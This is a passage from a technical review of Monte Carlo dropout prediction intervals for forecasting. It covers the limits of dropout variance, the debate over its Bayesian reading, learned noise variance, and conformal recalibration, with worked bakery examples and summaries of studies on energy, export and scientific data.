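Foong and colleagues also proved that a network with two hidden layers can in principle produce almost any pattern of V, including a bulge in the gap, so the limit is not inherent in dropout. But training did not produce such patterns in their experiments. Between two clusters of data, the dropout standard deviation was often only about a tenth of that from a Gaussian process equivalent to an infinitely wide network. At the clusters, it was somewhat too large. Adding layers didn't help. When they started from networks that already had the correct bulge, training removed it, so the objective was at least part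 of the reason the bulge was missing.

They then tested whether this mattered on a real data set, with 11,934 records and 14 inputs describing naval propulsion systems. They started with five training points and added 50 more one at a time, each time choosing the point with the largest model variance. If V marks the regions where the model knows least, this should work better than choosing at random. Errors are on a scale where forecasting the average every time scores about 1:

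| Model | Error, points chosen by variance | Error, points chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (one-layer equivalent) | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout, two hidden layers | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Dropout, three hidden layers | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Dropout, four hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, selecting points by V tripled the error. The network kept choosing points from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because V did not fall there. Osband and colleagues had described this failure, and here it occurred on data that had not been duplicated. With three layers, selecting points by V reduced the error by about a tenth, compared with two-thirds for the Gaussian process, so V carried some information but not much.

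### Is the dropout distribution a posterior?

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) dispute the Bayesian interpretation of MC dropout. With dropout on P weights, the passes can produce at most 2^P networks, each with a different subset of the trained weights set to zero. For a regression with ten weights, they plotted all 1,024 functions. None was the true function, so the supposed posterior gave the true function zero probability. The functions also formed several separate groups, although the exact posterior has a single peak. The groups' positions came from setting weights to zero and did not reflect what the data left uncertain.

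The zero probability is not necessarily a problem for a prediction interval, because a forecaster needs only the spread of the outputs, and a finite set of functions can have the right spread without containing the true one. The origin of the spread is a more serious problem. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading dropout as a different Bayesian model, whose prior includes a random switch for every weight. Training fits a single value for each weight but never updates the switches, which keep the probability the user chose. In the one-weight model, those switches are the only source of V.

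In the thesis *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), Gal had already examined a similar interpretation, in which dropout approximates the posterior of a model whose weights can be exactly zero. The thesis also gives a procedure for optimising the dropout rate, so supporters of the Bayesian reading recognised early on that the rate needed attention.

Many users still choose the dropout rate for other reasons. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) notes that most applications set it arbitrarily, often at 50%, or by grid search, and proposes another method. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) used a grid search and chose 12.5% because that rate gave the most accurate classifications. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that a rate chosen for training does not by itself measure uncertainty.

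### Learning the rate or training several networks

*Concrete Dropout* answers the objection about the rate by learning the rate during training, with the same gradient methods that fit the weights. In the one-weight model, a learned rate could correct the scale of V. To match the least-squares variance with w = 2 and σ = s = 1, the rate would have to be about 0.25% after a hundred observations and 0.000025% after a million. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation, but note that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how close it comes to the exact posterior.

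Learning the dropout rate doesn't necessarily correct how V varies across inputs. The same rate applies to every input, so learning it can lower V as more data arrive but can't raise V only in a gap in the training data. For a network with one hidden layer, the limit that Foong and colleagues proved holds whatever the dropout rate.

Training several networks addresses the shape more directly. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) notes that samples from dropout tend to be correlated, which reduces the variety of functions they represent. Separately trained networks can differ more, especially where no data force them to agree. If each network also uses dropout, the model variance is

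average V + variance between the networks' mean forecasts.

Suppose V is 9 everywhere, and the networks' mean forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 near the data and 6 in a gap. The model variance is then 9 + 1² = 10 near the data and 9 + 6² = 45 in the gap. With R = 16, η is √(10 + 16) ≈ 5.1 near the data and √(45 + 16) ≈ 7.8 in the gap. A single network would give η = 5 in both places.

This effect occurs only if the forecaster does not divide the variance between networks by the number of networks. Dividing it, as Calvo-Pardo and colleagues did, would reduce the variance in the gap from 36 to 1.2 with 30 networks.

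Networks can also give the same forecast by accident. Osband and colleagues give the example of an ensemble trained only on rewards of zero, which forecasts zero everywhere, even in situations absent from its training data. They add a different, fixed random network to each member before training. Training makes the combined forecasts similar where there are data, while the random networks keep them different elsewhere. For linear models with normal noise, a version of this procedure that also adds noise to the training outcomes reproduces the exact Bayesian posterior. The drawback of any ensemble is the extra computation, since ten networks take ten times as much to train as one.

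### The interval after a change of regime

A change of regime is a lasting change in the process that generates the data. When one happens, the residual noise term R stays the same until the forecaster recomputes it, and the dropout term V may barely change, so the interval keeps roughly its old width while the errors grow.

In the 3-4-5 example, the 95% interval is plus or minus 9.8 loaves. If a rival bakery opens and the standard deviation of the errors doubles from 5 to 10, the interval contains 67% of outcomes. If the standard deviation stays at 5 but the forecasts are now 10 loaves too high on average, the interval contains 48%.

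The interval may even narrow. Suppose the network behaves like the one-weight model and its input is recent sales. If sales halve, V falls to a quarter of its value, from 9 to 2.25, and the interval shrinks to plus or minus 8.4. With an error standard deviation of 10, coverage is then 60%. Uber applied dropout in its encoder to try to make V respond to unfamiliar inputs. Another approach is to widen the interval after several outcomes have fallen outside it, which doesn't depend on V responding to the change.

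Errors can outgrow the dropout spread when a model takes its own forecasts as input. In a master's thesis, *Monte Carlo Dropout for Weather Forecasting*, Thorbensen (2025) applied dropout to Aurora, a large Microsoft weather model that forecasts one step at a time and uses each forecast as input for the next. Thorbensen used dropout rates of 5%, 10% and 15% and three, five or eight passes, and divided the spread of the passes by the root mean square error of their average. This ratio is close to 1 for a well-calibrated ensemble. For temperature and wind, the average ratios were between 0.04 and 0.39, and they fell steeply in the first few steps as errors accumulated. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, 95% intervals based on that spread alone would contain about 6% to 56% of outcomes.

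This is weak evidence about dropout in general. The test covered forecasts from only five days in January 2022. Aurora's developers had trained it by skipping whole blocks of layers instead of using ordinary dropout, so the network had not learned to work with individual units switched off, as they were in these passes. Thorbensen also fed the average of the passes back into the model at each step. This kept the passes from drifting apart, so their spread could not accumulate as the errors did.

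The forecasts themselves were poor, which suggests a fault in the set-up. Even without dropout, the temperature error was 13 degrees, and the correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal climate was about zero. At a 5% dropout rate, increasing the number of passes from three to five raised the temperature error from 7 degrees to 17, although averaging more passes should not make a forecast that much worse. A fairer test would run each pass forward separately, over a longer period, using a model trained with the same kind of dropout.

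A second example, from drug discovery, involves prediction but not forecasting. In *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, Badkul and Xie (2025) predicted how strongly molecules bind to proteins and tested the predictions on molecules whose core structures did not appear in the training data. Intervals from 50 dropout passes had a target coverage of 90% but contained 16% of outcomes.

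Unfamiliar molecules were probably not the main reason the dropout intervals were too narrow. The intervals had no noise term, so they would have been too narrow for familiar molecules as well. Badkul and Xie did not report dropout coverage for a random split of the data, but they did report it for two other kinds of uncalibrated interval. Coverage was only slightly lower for molecules with new core structures than with the random split, at 48% instead of 52% for one kind and 40% instead of 42% for the other.

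Constant-width intervals, set from errors on held-out data, contained 91% of outcomes for the new structures. Errors evidently grew little in this test, so a constant noise term was enough. These intervals were almost 11 times as wide as the dropout intervals. If the dropout network's errors were of similar size and roughly normal, adding V to R would have widened the interval by less than 1%, so its width would have been almost the same for every molecule.

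## Energy and export series with a varying noise level

An interval of nearly constant width suits a series with constant noise. In electricity demand, power prices and farm exports, the noise can change with the hour, the season or the level of the series, and neither V nor a single R follows these changes.

### Quiet and noisy days

Suppose a bakery's forecast errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 2 loaves on half the days and 6 on the other half. R is then (4 + 36)/2 = 20. If V is negligible, every 95% interval extends 1.96 × √20 ≈ 8.8 loaves on each side of the forecast.

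On quiet days, the 95% intervals extend 4.4 standard deviations on either side of their center and miss about one outcome in 85,000. On noisy days, they extend 1.46 standard deviations and contain 85.6% of outcomes. Average coverage is 92.8%, 2.2 points below the target. For 90% intervals, average coverage is 89.0%, which a forecaster with 1,000 test days could not reliably distinguish from 90%.

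Widening every interval to plus or minus 9.9 loaves would bring average coverage to 95%, but coverage would be 100% on quiet days and 90% on noisy ones. Correct intervals would be plus or minus 3.9 loaves on quiet days and plus or minus 11.8 on noisy ones. They would cover 95% of outcomes on both kinds of day and be a fifth narrower on average.

A forecaster who knows which days are noisy can compute a separate R for each kind of day, as Chen and colleagues did for each hour of the day. But the groups soon become small. Splitting a year of hourly errors by hour, season and weekday or weekend gives 192 groups of about 46 errors each, and a standard deviation estimated from 46 independent normal errors is typically off by 10%. Noise that depends on a continuous quantity such as temperature has no natural groups.

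### A second output for the variance

Mean-variance estimation avoids the groups by giving the network two outputs, the forecast f(x) and a noise variance S(x), both of which depend on the input. Training minimises the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one observation is, apart from a constant,

½ log S(x) + (y − f(x))² / (2S(x)).

The first part of the loss penalises a needlessly large variance, and the second part penalises a variance that is too small for the error. For an error of 6 loaves, the loss is 5.19 if S is 4, 2.29 if S is 36 and 3.04 if S is 400. Over many similar inputs, the average loss is lowest when S equals the mean squared error on those inputs. In the bakery example, a constant S of 20 gives an average loss of 2.00, while an S of 4 on quiet days and 36 on noisy days lowers it to 1.74.

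The noisy days don't need labels, but the inputs must contain something that distinguishes them. The variance must stay positive, so many networks pass the second output through a function such as Softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), which is positive for every u.

With Monte Carlo dropout, each pass gives a forecast and a variance. The forecaster averages the variances to get S̄(x), computes V from the forecasts as before, and uses

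η² = V(x) + S̄(x).

*Prediction intervals for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes mean-variance estimation and dropout as complementary, because the first accounts for changing noise and the second for uncertainty about the weights.

To see what each term contributes, suppose that the network's own error has a variance of 5 on every day and that V measures it correctly. The total error variance is then 9 on quiet days and 41 on noisy ones. If S̄ also equals the true noise, 95% intervals have the following coverage:

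| Variance used | Quiet days | Noisy days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| V alone | 85.6% | 50.6% | 68.1% |
| Learned noise alone | 80.9% | 93.4% | 87.1% |
| V + constant noise of 20 | 99.9% | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| V + learned noise | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Leaving out V does the most harm on quiet days, when the network's own error makes up more than half of the total, and leaving out the noise does the most on noisy days.

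### Energy series and durian exports

Serpell, Araya and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing model uncertainty in probabilistic forecasting using Monte Carlo dropout*, added dropout to mean-variance estimation. They argued that networks with a learned variance capture the noise but ignore the uncertainty from limited data. They tested the combination on seven energy series and recommended it as an easy way to improve existing models.

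Kummaraka and Srisuradetchai (2024), in *Time-Series Interval Forecasting with Dual-Output Monte Carlo Dropout*, applied a similar design to Thailand's exports of durian fruit. Their training loss combined the squared error with a variance passed through Softplus. The network forecast each month from values up to 12 months earlier.

Durian exports have grown along a roughly quadratic trend, so Kummaraka and Srisuradetchai first divided the series by a fitted trend. Like Uber's use of logarithms, this accounts for noise that grows in proportion to the level, so the learned variance only needs to capture the remaining changes in noise, such as those between seasons.

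Kummaraka and Srisuradetchai tried dropout rates from 20% to 70%, often with different rates in different layers, and kept the settings with the lowest error on validation data. They therefore chose the rate for accuracy, although it also determines the size of V.

The network's root mean square error was about 10% lower than that of a seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average (SARIMA) model, a standard statistical method that forecasts from past values and past errors. The network's intervals were also narrower and held a larger share of outcomes. The more accurate forecasts alone would allow intervals about 10% narrower at the same coverage. The comparison does not show how much V or the learned variance contributed, because the SARIMA intervals used neither. Coverage is also hard to measure with monthly data. With ten years of exports, dropping the first 12 months and holding out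 a fifth of the rest would give a test set of about 22 outcomes, and the standard error at 95% coverage would be 4.6 percentage points.

Kummaraka and Srisuradetchai (2025), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Neural Networks for Forecasting Sinusoidal Time Series*, left out the noise term. Their 95% intervals were the mean of 20,000 dropout passes plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. They tested the intervals on airline passenger numbers and six simulated series, one of which had noise that changed over time, and described them as well calibrated. But without a noise term, the spread can match the errors only if the dropout variance happens to be the right size. In the network they chose for the first series, the dropout rate fell from 60% in the first hidden layer to 20% in the fifth, and rates that high can produce a wide spread regardless of the noise level.

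Dropout alone also seems to have produced wide intervals for electricity prices. In *Bayesian Neural Networks with Monte Carlo Dropout for Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, Das and Schlüter (2025) forecast hourly German prices for 2023, using 1,000 passes and no noise term. They chose among dropout rates of 20%, 30% and 40% by validation error. Their 90% intervals were 80.9 euros per megawatt-hour wide on average. They report a coverage of 0.11 and interpret it as undercoverage.

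That figure is more likely to be the share of prices outside the intervals. The intervals reached about 40 euros on each side of forecasts whose mean absolute error was 20 euros, so they can hardly have missed 89% of prices. The least accurate of the three models that Das and Schlüter compared also had the highest figure, 0.26, although its intervals were similarly wide. The reported continuous ranked probability scores do not help settle the question, because for all three models they are almost exactly half the mean absolute error, which is the pinball loss of a median forecast and does not depend on the interval's width.

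If coverage was about 89%, the dropout spread was as large as the whole forecast error. Dividing the average half-width by 1.645 gives a standard deviation of about 25 euros, compared with a root mean square error of 23. Adding R to a V this large would raise the coverage of the 90% intervals to about 98% if the errors were normal.

### What the learned variance absorbs

A learned variance can also cause double counting, as held-out residuals do. Training fits S(x) to the network's own residuals, so S(x) includes any error that the network makes repeatedly for similar inputs. If the noise variance is 16 and the forecast is always 3 loaves too low on Saturdays, the best S(x) for Saturdays is 16 + 3² = 25.

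The loss can make such misfit persist. Its slope with respect to the forecast is proportional to the error divided by S, so an error on a day with an S of 36 has one-ninth the influence of an equal error on a day with an S of 4. This is desirable if the larger errors are noise, but if they come from a pattern the network has not yet learned, training may end with a large variance instead of a better forecast.

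Dropout also increases S, because the average squared residual over the training passes is (y − f̄)² + V. The best S is therefore the training error of the average forecast plus V. This S is correct if V equals the true model uncertainty. In the earlier example of four Mondays, the squared training residuals averaged 12 and the correct V was 4, so S would be 16, which is the noise variance. Adding V then gives the correct total variance, 20.

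The sum is too large if V exceeds the true model uncertainty, as dropout variance can when data are plentiful. Suppose the noise variance is 16, the average forecast is almost perfect and V is 9. Then S is 16 + 9 = 25, and adding V gives 34, more than twice the actual error variance. The intervals are 46% too wide, and the nominal 95% intervals contain 99.6% of outcomes.

In *VAR-PZnn*, Satheesh-Sheeba, Sánchez-Sáez and colleagues (2026) added the two terms and found excess coverage. They predicted the redshifts of active galactic nuclei, the bright centres of galaxies where matter falls into a black hole. Redshift is the stretching of light by the expansion of the universe, which astronomers use to infer distance. They trained the network on 43,618 objects, and it predicted a mixture of three normal distributions for each one. They used a dropout rate of 20% and 50 passes, and added V to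 the average variance of the mixtures.

On 14,555 test objects, coverage was above nominal at every level, by an average of 9.3 percentage points (a mean calibration error of 0.093). Satheesh-Sheeba and colleagues call the intervals slightly conservative and attribute the excess to "partial redundancy" between the learned variance and the dropout variance. They chose not to recalibrate because they preferred to give users of their catalogue a cautious error estimate.

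The excess is larger than "slightly" suggests. If the errors are normal and every interval is too wide by the same factor k, the mean excess over all levels is (2/π) arctan(k) − ½. An excess of 0.093 corresponds to k ≈ 1.34, so the intervals were roughly a third too wide and the variance was about 1.8 times the correct value. If S absorbed V during training, this would happen with V at only 0.4 times the actual squared error.

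Outliers could also have inflated the learned variance, as they can inflate R. The redshift estimates were badly wrong for 8.2% of the test objects. Measuring coverage with and without V would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Variance learned from overfitted residuals

The opposite failure occurs when the network fits its training data too closely. If the forecast exactly matches a training outcome, the squared error is zero and the loss keeps falling as S approaches zero. A large network that trains for too long can therefore memorise the outcomes and predict almost no noise.

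Suppose the errors on new data have a standard deviation of 4 loaves, but the training residuals have a standard deviation of 2. A 95% interval based on the learned variance then extends 3.9 loaves to each side and contains 67% of new outcomes. V would have to be 12, three times the learned variance, for the total variance to match that of the new errors.

Short series are most at risk. With the data split that Kummaraka and Srisuradetchai used, ten years of monthly exports would leave about 69 months for training networks with layers of 100 units or more. Dropout and stopping the training when the validation loss no longer falls both reduce the risk. Satheesh-Sheeba and colleagues did both, and their validation loss stayed close to the training loss, which is consistent with their intervals being too wide instead of too narrow. A forecaster can also fit the variance to residuals from held-out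 data, but this leaves fewer observations for fitting the forecast.

### Average and pointwise coverage

Empirical coverage on one test set can miss all of these errors. Sluijterman and colleagues distinguish marginal coverage, which is averaged over all inputs, from pointwise coverage, which is conditional on a single input. In their example, a weatherman reaches 90% marginal coverage by predicting a single temperature that is always wrong on three days a month and a range from −100 to 100 degrees on the rest.

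Even marginal coverage is hard to measure on one data set, because a different training sample would have produced different intervals. Sluijterman and colleagues fitted a straight line to 25 simulated points, built an 80% interval that is exactly correct in theory, and measured its coverage on 500 new points. Over 500 repetitions, coverage ranged from 58% to 92%. Random variation in the 500 test points accounts for a standard deviation of only 1.8 percentage points, so most of the variation in coverage came from the training samples.

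They therefore propose a test on simulated data:

1. Choose a true function and a noise distribution.
2. Simulate a set of test inputs and keep it fixed.
3. Simulate a training set, train the model and build the intervals. Repeat this 100 times with new training sets.
4. For each test input, calculate the probability that a new outcome falls inside each of the 100 intervals, which follows from the known noise distribution, and average these probabilities.
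5. Compare the resulting coverages with the nominal level, and report the average width.

The comparison uses a Brier score, the average squared difference between the coverage at each input and the nominal coverage. It equals the squared error of the average coverage plus the variance of coverage across inputs, so intervals with correct coverage only on average score badly. For the bakery's constant intervals of plus or minus 8.8 loaves, the score is (0.050² + 0.094²)/2 ≈ 0.0057. The error in average coverage accounts for less than a tenth of this score.

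Sluijterman and colleagues used the test to compare a constant noise term with a learned one. They simulated a cubic curve with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 + x², for x between −0.5 and 0.5, and trained on 1,000 points. One method combined 50 bootstrap networks with a constant noise term from held-out data. The other used 100 passes through a two-output network that also learned its dropout rate.

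The bootstrap intervals had a mean coverage slightly closer to the 90% target, but their Brier score was 0.011, compared with 0.0011 for the dropout intervals. The square roots of these scores correspond to typical coverage errors of 10 percentage points for the bootstrap and 3 for dropout.

The constant noise term explains almost all of the bootstrap's score. If the forecasts were perfect and the noise term equalled the average noise variance, the intervals would contain 99.9% of outcomes at x = 0 and 65% at either end of the range. Average coverage would still be 90.3%, and the Brier score would be 0.012.

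A learned variance does not always do better than a constant one. In the 2023 revision of their paper, Sluijterman and colleagues also simulated Boston house prices with noise that varied between houses. They fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to the real prices and treated its predictions as the true function. They then fitted a second forest to the squared residuals to get the noise variance. With 366 training houses and 13 inputs, the 80% intervals had a Brier score of 0.032 for dropout with learned noise and 0.027 for the bootstrap with constant noise. Coverage for an individual house was therefore typically off by 16 to 18 percentage points with either method, although average coverage was close to 80% in most simulations. The dropout intervals were much narrower, with an average width of 8.3 compared with 14.2.

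A forecaster has only one history of an electricity or export series, but can simulate a hundred with a method similar to the Boston procedure. The simulation must also reproduce the dependence between successive periods, which the Boston procedure ignores because it treats houses as independent. Testing an interval method on simulated series is only as reliable as the assumed noise. If the model of the squared residuals misses a noisy season, the simulated series will lack that season too, and an interval method that fails there will pass the test.

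## Recalibrating the interval on held-out errors

When η is wrong or the errors are not normal, a forecaster can use conformal calibration, which replaces the normal quantile z with a multiplier set from a quantile of errors on held-out data. This method assumes no particular error distribution, so heavy tails do not invalidate it.

### The ratio method

The forecaster first trains the network, computes R and fixes every setting, including the dropout rate. With n further held-out observations, the steps for an interval with coverage 1 − α are:

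1. Forecast each observation and compute its η.
2. Divide the absolute forecast error by that η.
3. Sort the n ratios from smallest to largest.
4. Take the ratio at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Use this ratio in place of z, so that each new interval is the forecast plus or minus the ratio times η.

With 99 held-out observations and a target of 90%, α is 0.1 and the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest ratio is 2.3. This replaces the normal quantile of 1.645, so the old intervals were too narrow and the new ones are 40% wider. With η = 5, the interval grows from ±8.2 loaves to ±11.5.

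The method can also narrow intervals. In the 3-4-5 example, suppose the residual term of 4 was already the total error, so η = 5 counted the model's error twice. If the errors are normal, the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the learned multiplier for a 95% interval is about 1.57 instead of 1.96. The interval returns to plus or minus 7.8 without any correction to V or R.

Each coverage level needs its own multiplier. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that an uncertainty estimate such as a standard deviation need not scale properly with α, so a multiplier that works at 90% may fail at 99%.

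The learned ratio must also replace z, not multiply it. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators*, Kobayashi, Garg and colleagues (2025) multiplied the ratio by 1.96, the z value for a 95% interval. They used ten dropout passes to estimate turbulence in a box of fluid, stress in a stretched metal bar and cosmic radiation across the globe. Their 95% intervals contained between 98.6% and 99.7% of the true values on average. The learned ratio alone is already set to give 95% coverage, so the extra factor almost doubled the width unnecessarily.

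### The guarantee and its condition

The method guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − α if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. *CLAPS* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard proof. An interval contains the outcome exactly when the new case's ratio is no larger than the learned multiplier. Under exchangeability, the new ratio is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 ratios. With 99 calibration cases, it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest of the 100 ratios.

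The proof holds even if V measures nothing. A poor η makes the intervals inefficient, but their average coverage is still correct. But the forecaster must fix the formula for η before looking at the calibration errors. If R is computed from those same errors, they affect their own ratios through R and the new error does not, so the guarantee is only approximate.

Calibration also requires at least 19 cases for a 95% interval and 99 for a 99% interval. With fewer cases, the rank in step 4 is larger than n, and no finite interval has the guarantee.

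The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage of a 90% interval varies from set to set around 90%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points.

The coverage of a recalibrated interval is also an average over new cases. Each of Kobayashi and colleagues' radiation maps covered 65,341 locations, and average coverage was 98.6%. On the worst day, the intervals contained the true dose at only about 1% of locations, even though they were almost twice as wide as the method required.

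Time series usually violate exchangeability. Sales may grow, noise may change with the season, and a large error on Monday may make one on Tuesday more likely. If a bakery learns its multiplier in a quiet summer, and its normally distributed errors have a 50% larger standard deviation in December while η stays the same, its 90% interval will contain 73% of December outcomes. The ratio method therefore depends on a representative validation period as much as R does.

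### Six collections of time series

In *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) tested how well calibration works when exchangeability is doubtful. They used 130 series from six collections: weekly and daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, monthly financial indicators (FRED-MD), daily pedestrian counts, and solar and wind power. They trained on the first 70% of each series, calibrated on the next 20% and tested on the last 10%.

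They used an LSTM, a temporal convolutional network and a small transformer to forecast one step ahead from the three latest values. The dropout rate was 20% in the dense layers, and each forecast used 100 passes. For the dropout-scaled intervals, they divided each error by the standard deviation of the passes, so η was √V, with no R. For comparison, they built constant-width intervals from the same forecasts by taking a quantile of the unscaled errors. They recomputed both multipliers after each new outcome.

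Before calibration, these intervals, which left out the noise, were far too narrow on a simulated series with varying noise. Schweizer and colleagues call this "severe undercoverage". After calibration, the 90% intervals on the real series had the following average coverage. The ranges cover the three networks:

| Collection | Constant width | Dropout-scaled width |
|---|---|---|
| M4 weekly | 90% | 75–84% |
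| M4 daily | 81–89% | 88–91% |
| FRED-MD | 83–92% | 87–94% |
| Pedestrian counts | 80–84% | 85–88% |
| Solar power | 90–91% | 89–91% |
| Wind power | 86–87% | 87–88% |

Calibration brought coverage close to 90% in most cases, but neither kind of interval reached that target for pedestrian counts. The test period for those counts included the COVID-19 pandemic, when past errors predicted new ones poorly.

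On the weekly M4 series, constant-width intervals reached 90% coverage with all three networks, while dropout-scaled intervals fell well short. The errors must have stayed about the same size as in the recent past, but their ratios to the dropout spread must have been less stable, so dividing by that spread made the calibration less reliable.

Schweizer and colleagues compared efficiency with a modified Winkler score, which penalizes misses more heavily if coverage is clearly too low. With the LSTM, dropout scaling improved the score by 27% on the daily M4 series and 25% on wind power. It worsened the score by 20% on the weekly M4 series and 14% on solar power, although it helped on solar power with the convolutional network. The scores varied widely within collections. For constant-width intervals on the daily M4 series, the standard deviation was 0.91 and the mean 0.51, so a few series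 probably account for much of the gain there.

On solar power, a better measure of noise helped more than dropout. An LSTM trained to predict quantiles scored 0.41 when its own spread set the relative widths, compared with 0.66 for dropout (lower is better). Solar output is zero at night and variable by day, and a network trained on quantiles can learn that pattern directly.

Dropout did help in a simulation where the series changed after calibration. Schweizer and colleagues trained and calibrated on a single sine wave, then added two new waves in the test period. Constant-width intervals were too narrow for the larger errors, while intervals that used the dropout spread widened and covered more outcomes. This widening differs from the flat bands that Djupskås and colleagues found in data gaps. The new waves probably took the series beyond its earlier range, and V tends to grow with the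 size of an input.

### Searching for a quantile level

A forecaster can also calibrate the quantiles of the dropout outputs instead of their standard deviation. Nava, Johny and colleagues (2026) did this in *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* to help engineers judge how far to trust a predicted product design. An uncalibrated 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the outputs. Nava and colleagues instead tried several percentile pairs on held-out data and kept the pair with 80% coverage.

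They tested the method on five data sets, with 562 training cases, 188 calibration cases and 250 test cases, and repeated each test 20 times. "Before" and "after" refer to the dropout intervals:

| Data set | Coverage before | Coverage after | Coverage, constant width | Width before | Width after | Constant width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 67% | 81% | 87% | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.05 |
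| GPU kernels | 53% | 77% | 85% | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Superconductors | 45% | 80% | 79% | 0.45 | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Blog posts | 50% | 80% | 83% | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| News popularity | 68% | 81% | 83% | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

Calibration corrected most of the undercoverage, but at a cost in width. For superconductors, the intervals became 2.4 times as wide.

Calibrated dropout intervals did not consistently improve on constant-width intervals. They were 32% narrower for news popularity but twice as wide for blog posts. For GPU kernels, they were 43% wider and still had lower coverage. For concrete, they were 20% narrower, partly because their coverage was lower. With normal errors, going from 87% to 81% coverage would by itself narrow the intervals by 13%.

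Searching for percentiles cannot reach the target coverage if too many outcomes lie outside the range of the dropout outputs, because the widest possible interval runs from the lowest output to the highest. The ratio method avoids this limit because its multiplier on the standard deviation can be as large as necessary.

### A single scale factor

A simpler correction multiplies every η by one number, chosen so that the standard deviations match the size of the observed errors, and then applies the usual normal quantiles. Vavrek, MacDonald and Lai (2026), in *Machine learning methods for spectroscopic information recovery under ultrafast photon pileup*, tried this on a network that estimates what share of the energy in a radiation detector came from a particular source. They used 200 dropout passes and no noise term, and the scale factor was 5.7. If the errors are normal, a 95% interval built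 from a standard deviation 5.7 times too small contains 27% of outcomes.

Vavrek and colleagues measured the average gap between nominal and empirical coverage over all levels. Scaling reduced this calibration error from 0.33 to 0.15. Isotonic recalibration reduced it to 0.05. This method fits a rising curve from nominal to empirical coverage, so it corrects each level separately.

The factor of 5.7 was probably too large for most cases. If the errors were normal and every interval was off by the same factor, a calibration error of 0.33 would mean the standard deviations were 3.7 times too small. Multiplying by 5.7 would then make the intervals about 56% too wide and leave an error of 0.14, close to the 0.15 that actually remained. A few cases with a very small dropout spread and a large error could have raised the factor. The ratio method is less sensitive to such cases because the ratio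 at a given rank does not depend on how large the ratios above it are.

Doyle (2025), in *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, used a conformal adjustment to remove most of the calibration error from networks that estimate treatment effects, the difference between a person's outcome with and without a treatment. On two kinds of simulated data, calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.005 and from 0.130 to 0.022. These results show how well calibration can work when held-out data resemble the test data, which is easy to arrange in a simulation, but not whether the intervals were right for each kind of person.

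### What dropout still contributes

Once a forecaster learns the multiplier, the overall scale of η has no effect on the intervals. If every η doubles, every ratio of error to η halves, and so does the learned multiplier. Dropout can affect only the relative widths of the intervals across cases. With η = √(V + R), dropout has little effect even on those if V is much smaller than R, because η is then almost constant.

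Suppose the dropout standard deviation is 1 loaf on half the days and 2 on the other half, and the errors are normal. The table compares 90% intervals scaled by dropout alone with intervals of constant width:

| Standard deviation of errors | Constant half-width | Dropout-scaled half-widths | Average, dropout-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6, rising with dropout | 7.8 | 4.9 and 9.9 | 7.4 |
| 4.5 on all days | 7.4 | 5.9 and 11.8 | 8.8 |

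When the errors rise with the dropout spread, scaling narrows the intervals by 6% on average. It also gives 90% coverage on both quiet and noisy days, whereas a constant width gives 99% on quiet days and 81% on noisy ones. When the errors are unrelated to the spread, scaling widens the intervals by 19%, which is more than it narrows them in the first case. Coverage is then 81% on days when the spread is small and 99% on days when it is large.

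The value of dropout thus depends on whether V is larger where errors are larger. In Doyle's three simulations, the rank correlation between dropout variance and the size of the error was 0.45, 0.21 and 0.42, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship between them. These errors are in the estimated effect and exclude outcome noise, so the correlation with ordinary forecast errors would probably be weaker. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.83 in the simulation where the test data differed strongly from the training data, but only 0.04 in the other two, where its members had probably learned nearly the same function.

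Doyle also measured dropout variance separately in the encoder and in the later layers, a comparison that Zhu and Laptev did not make at Uber. In the simulation with the strongest shift, encoder variance correlated at 0.53 with the error, while variance from the later layers had almost no correlation with it. On records of real twins, encoder variance was higher for people in sparsely sampled regions. These results give some support to Uber's choice of dropout in the encoder. But the variance identified unfamiliar cases only slightly better than chance, and Doyle does not recommend it for that purpose.

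Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that noise often matters more than model uncertainty for the relative widths of intervals. They used a network with a learned noise variance and added a model variance calculated from the weights of its last layer, not from dropout. On eight real data sets, with 90% intervals calibrated by the ratio method, constant-width intervals were 16.8% wider on average than intervals scaled by the learned noise alone. Adding the model variance narrowed the noise-scaled intervals by only 1.3%. In the fifth of cases farthest from the training data, the added variance raised coverage by about half a percentage point and left the width almost unchanged.

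Kim and colleagues also tested dropout with calibrated quantile regression, using it to scale the correction. This made the intervals about 3% narrower but worsened their Winkler score by about 4%. Both differences are about as large as the standard errors, so dropout had no clear effect.

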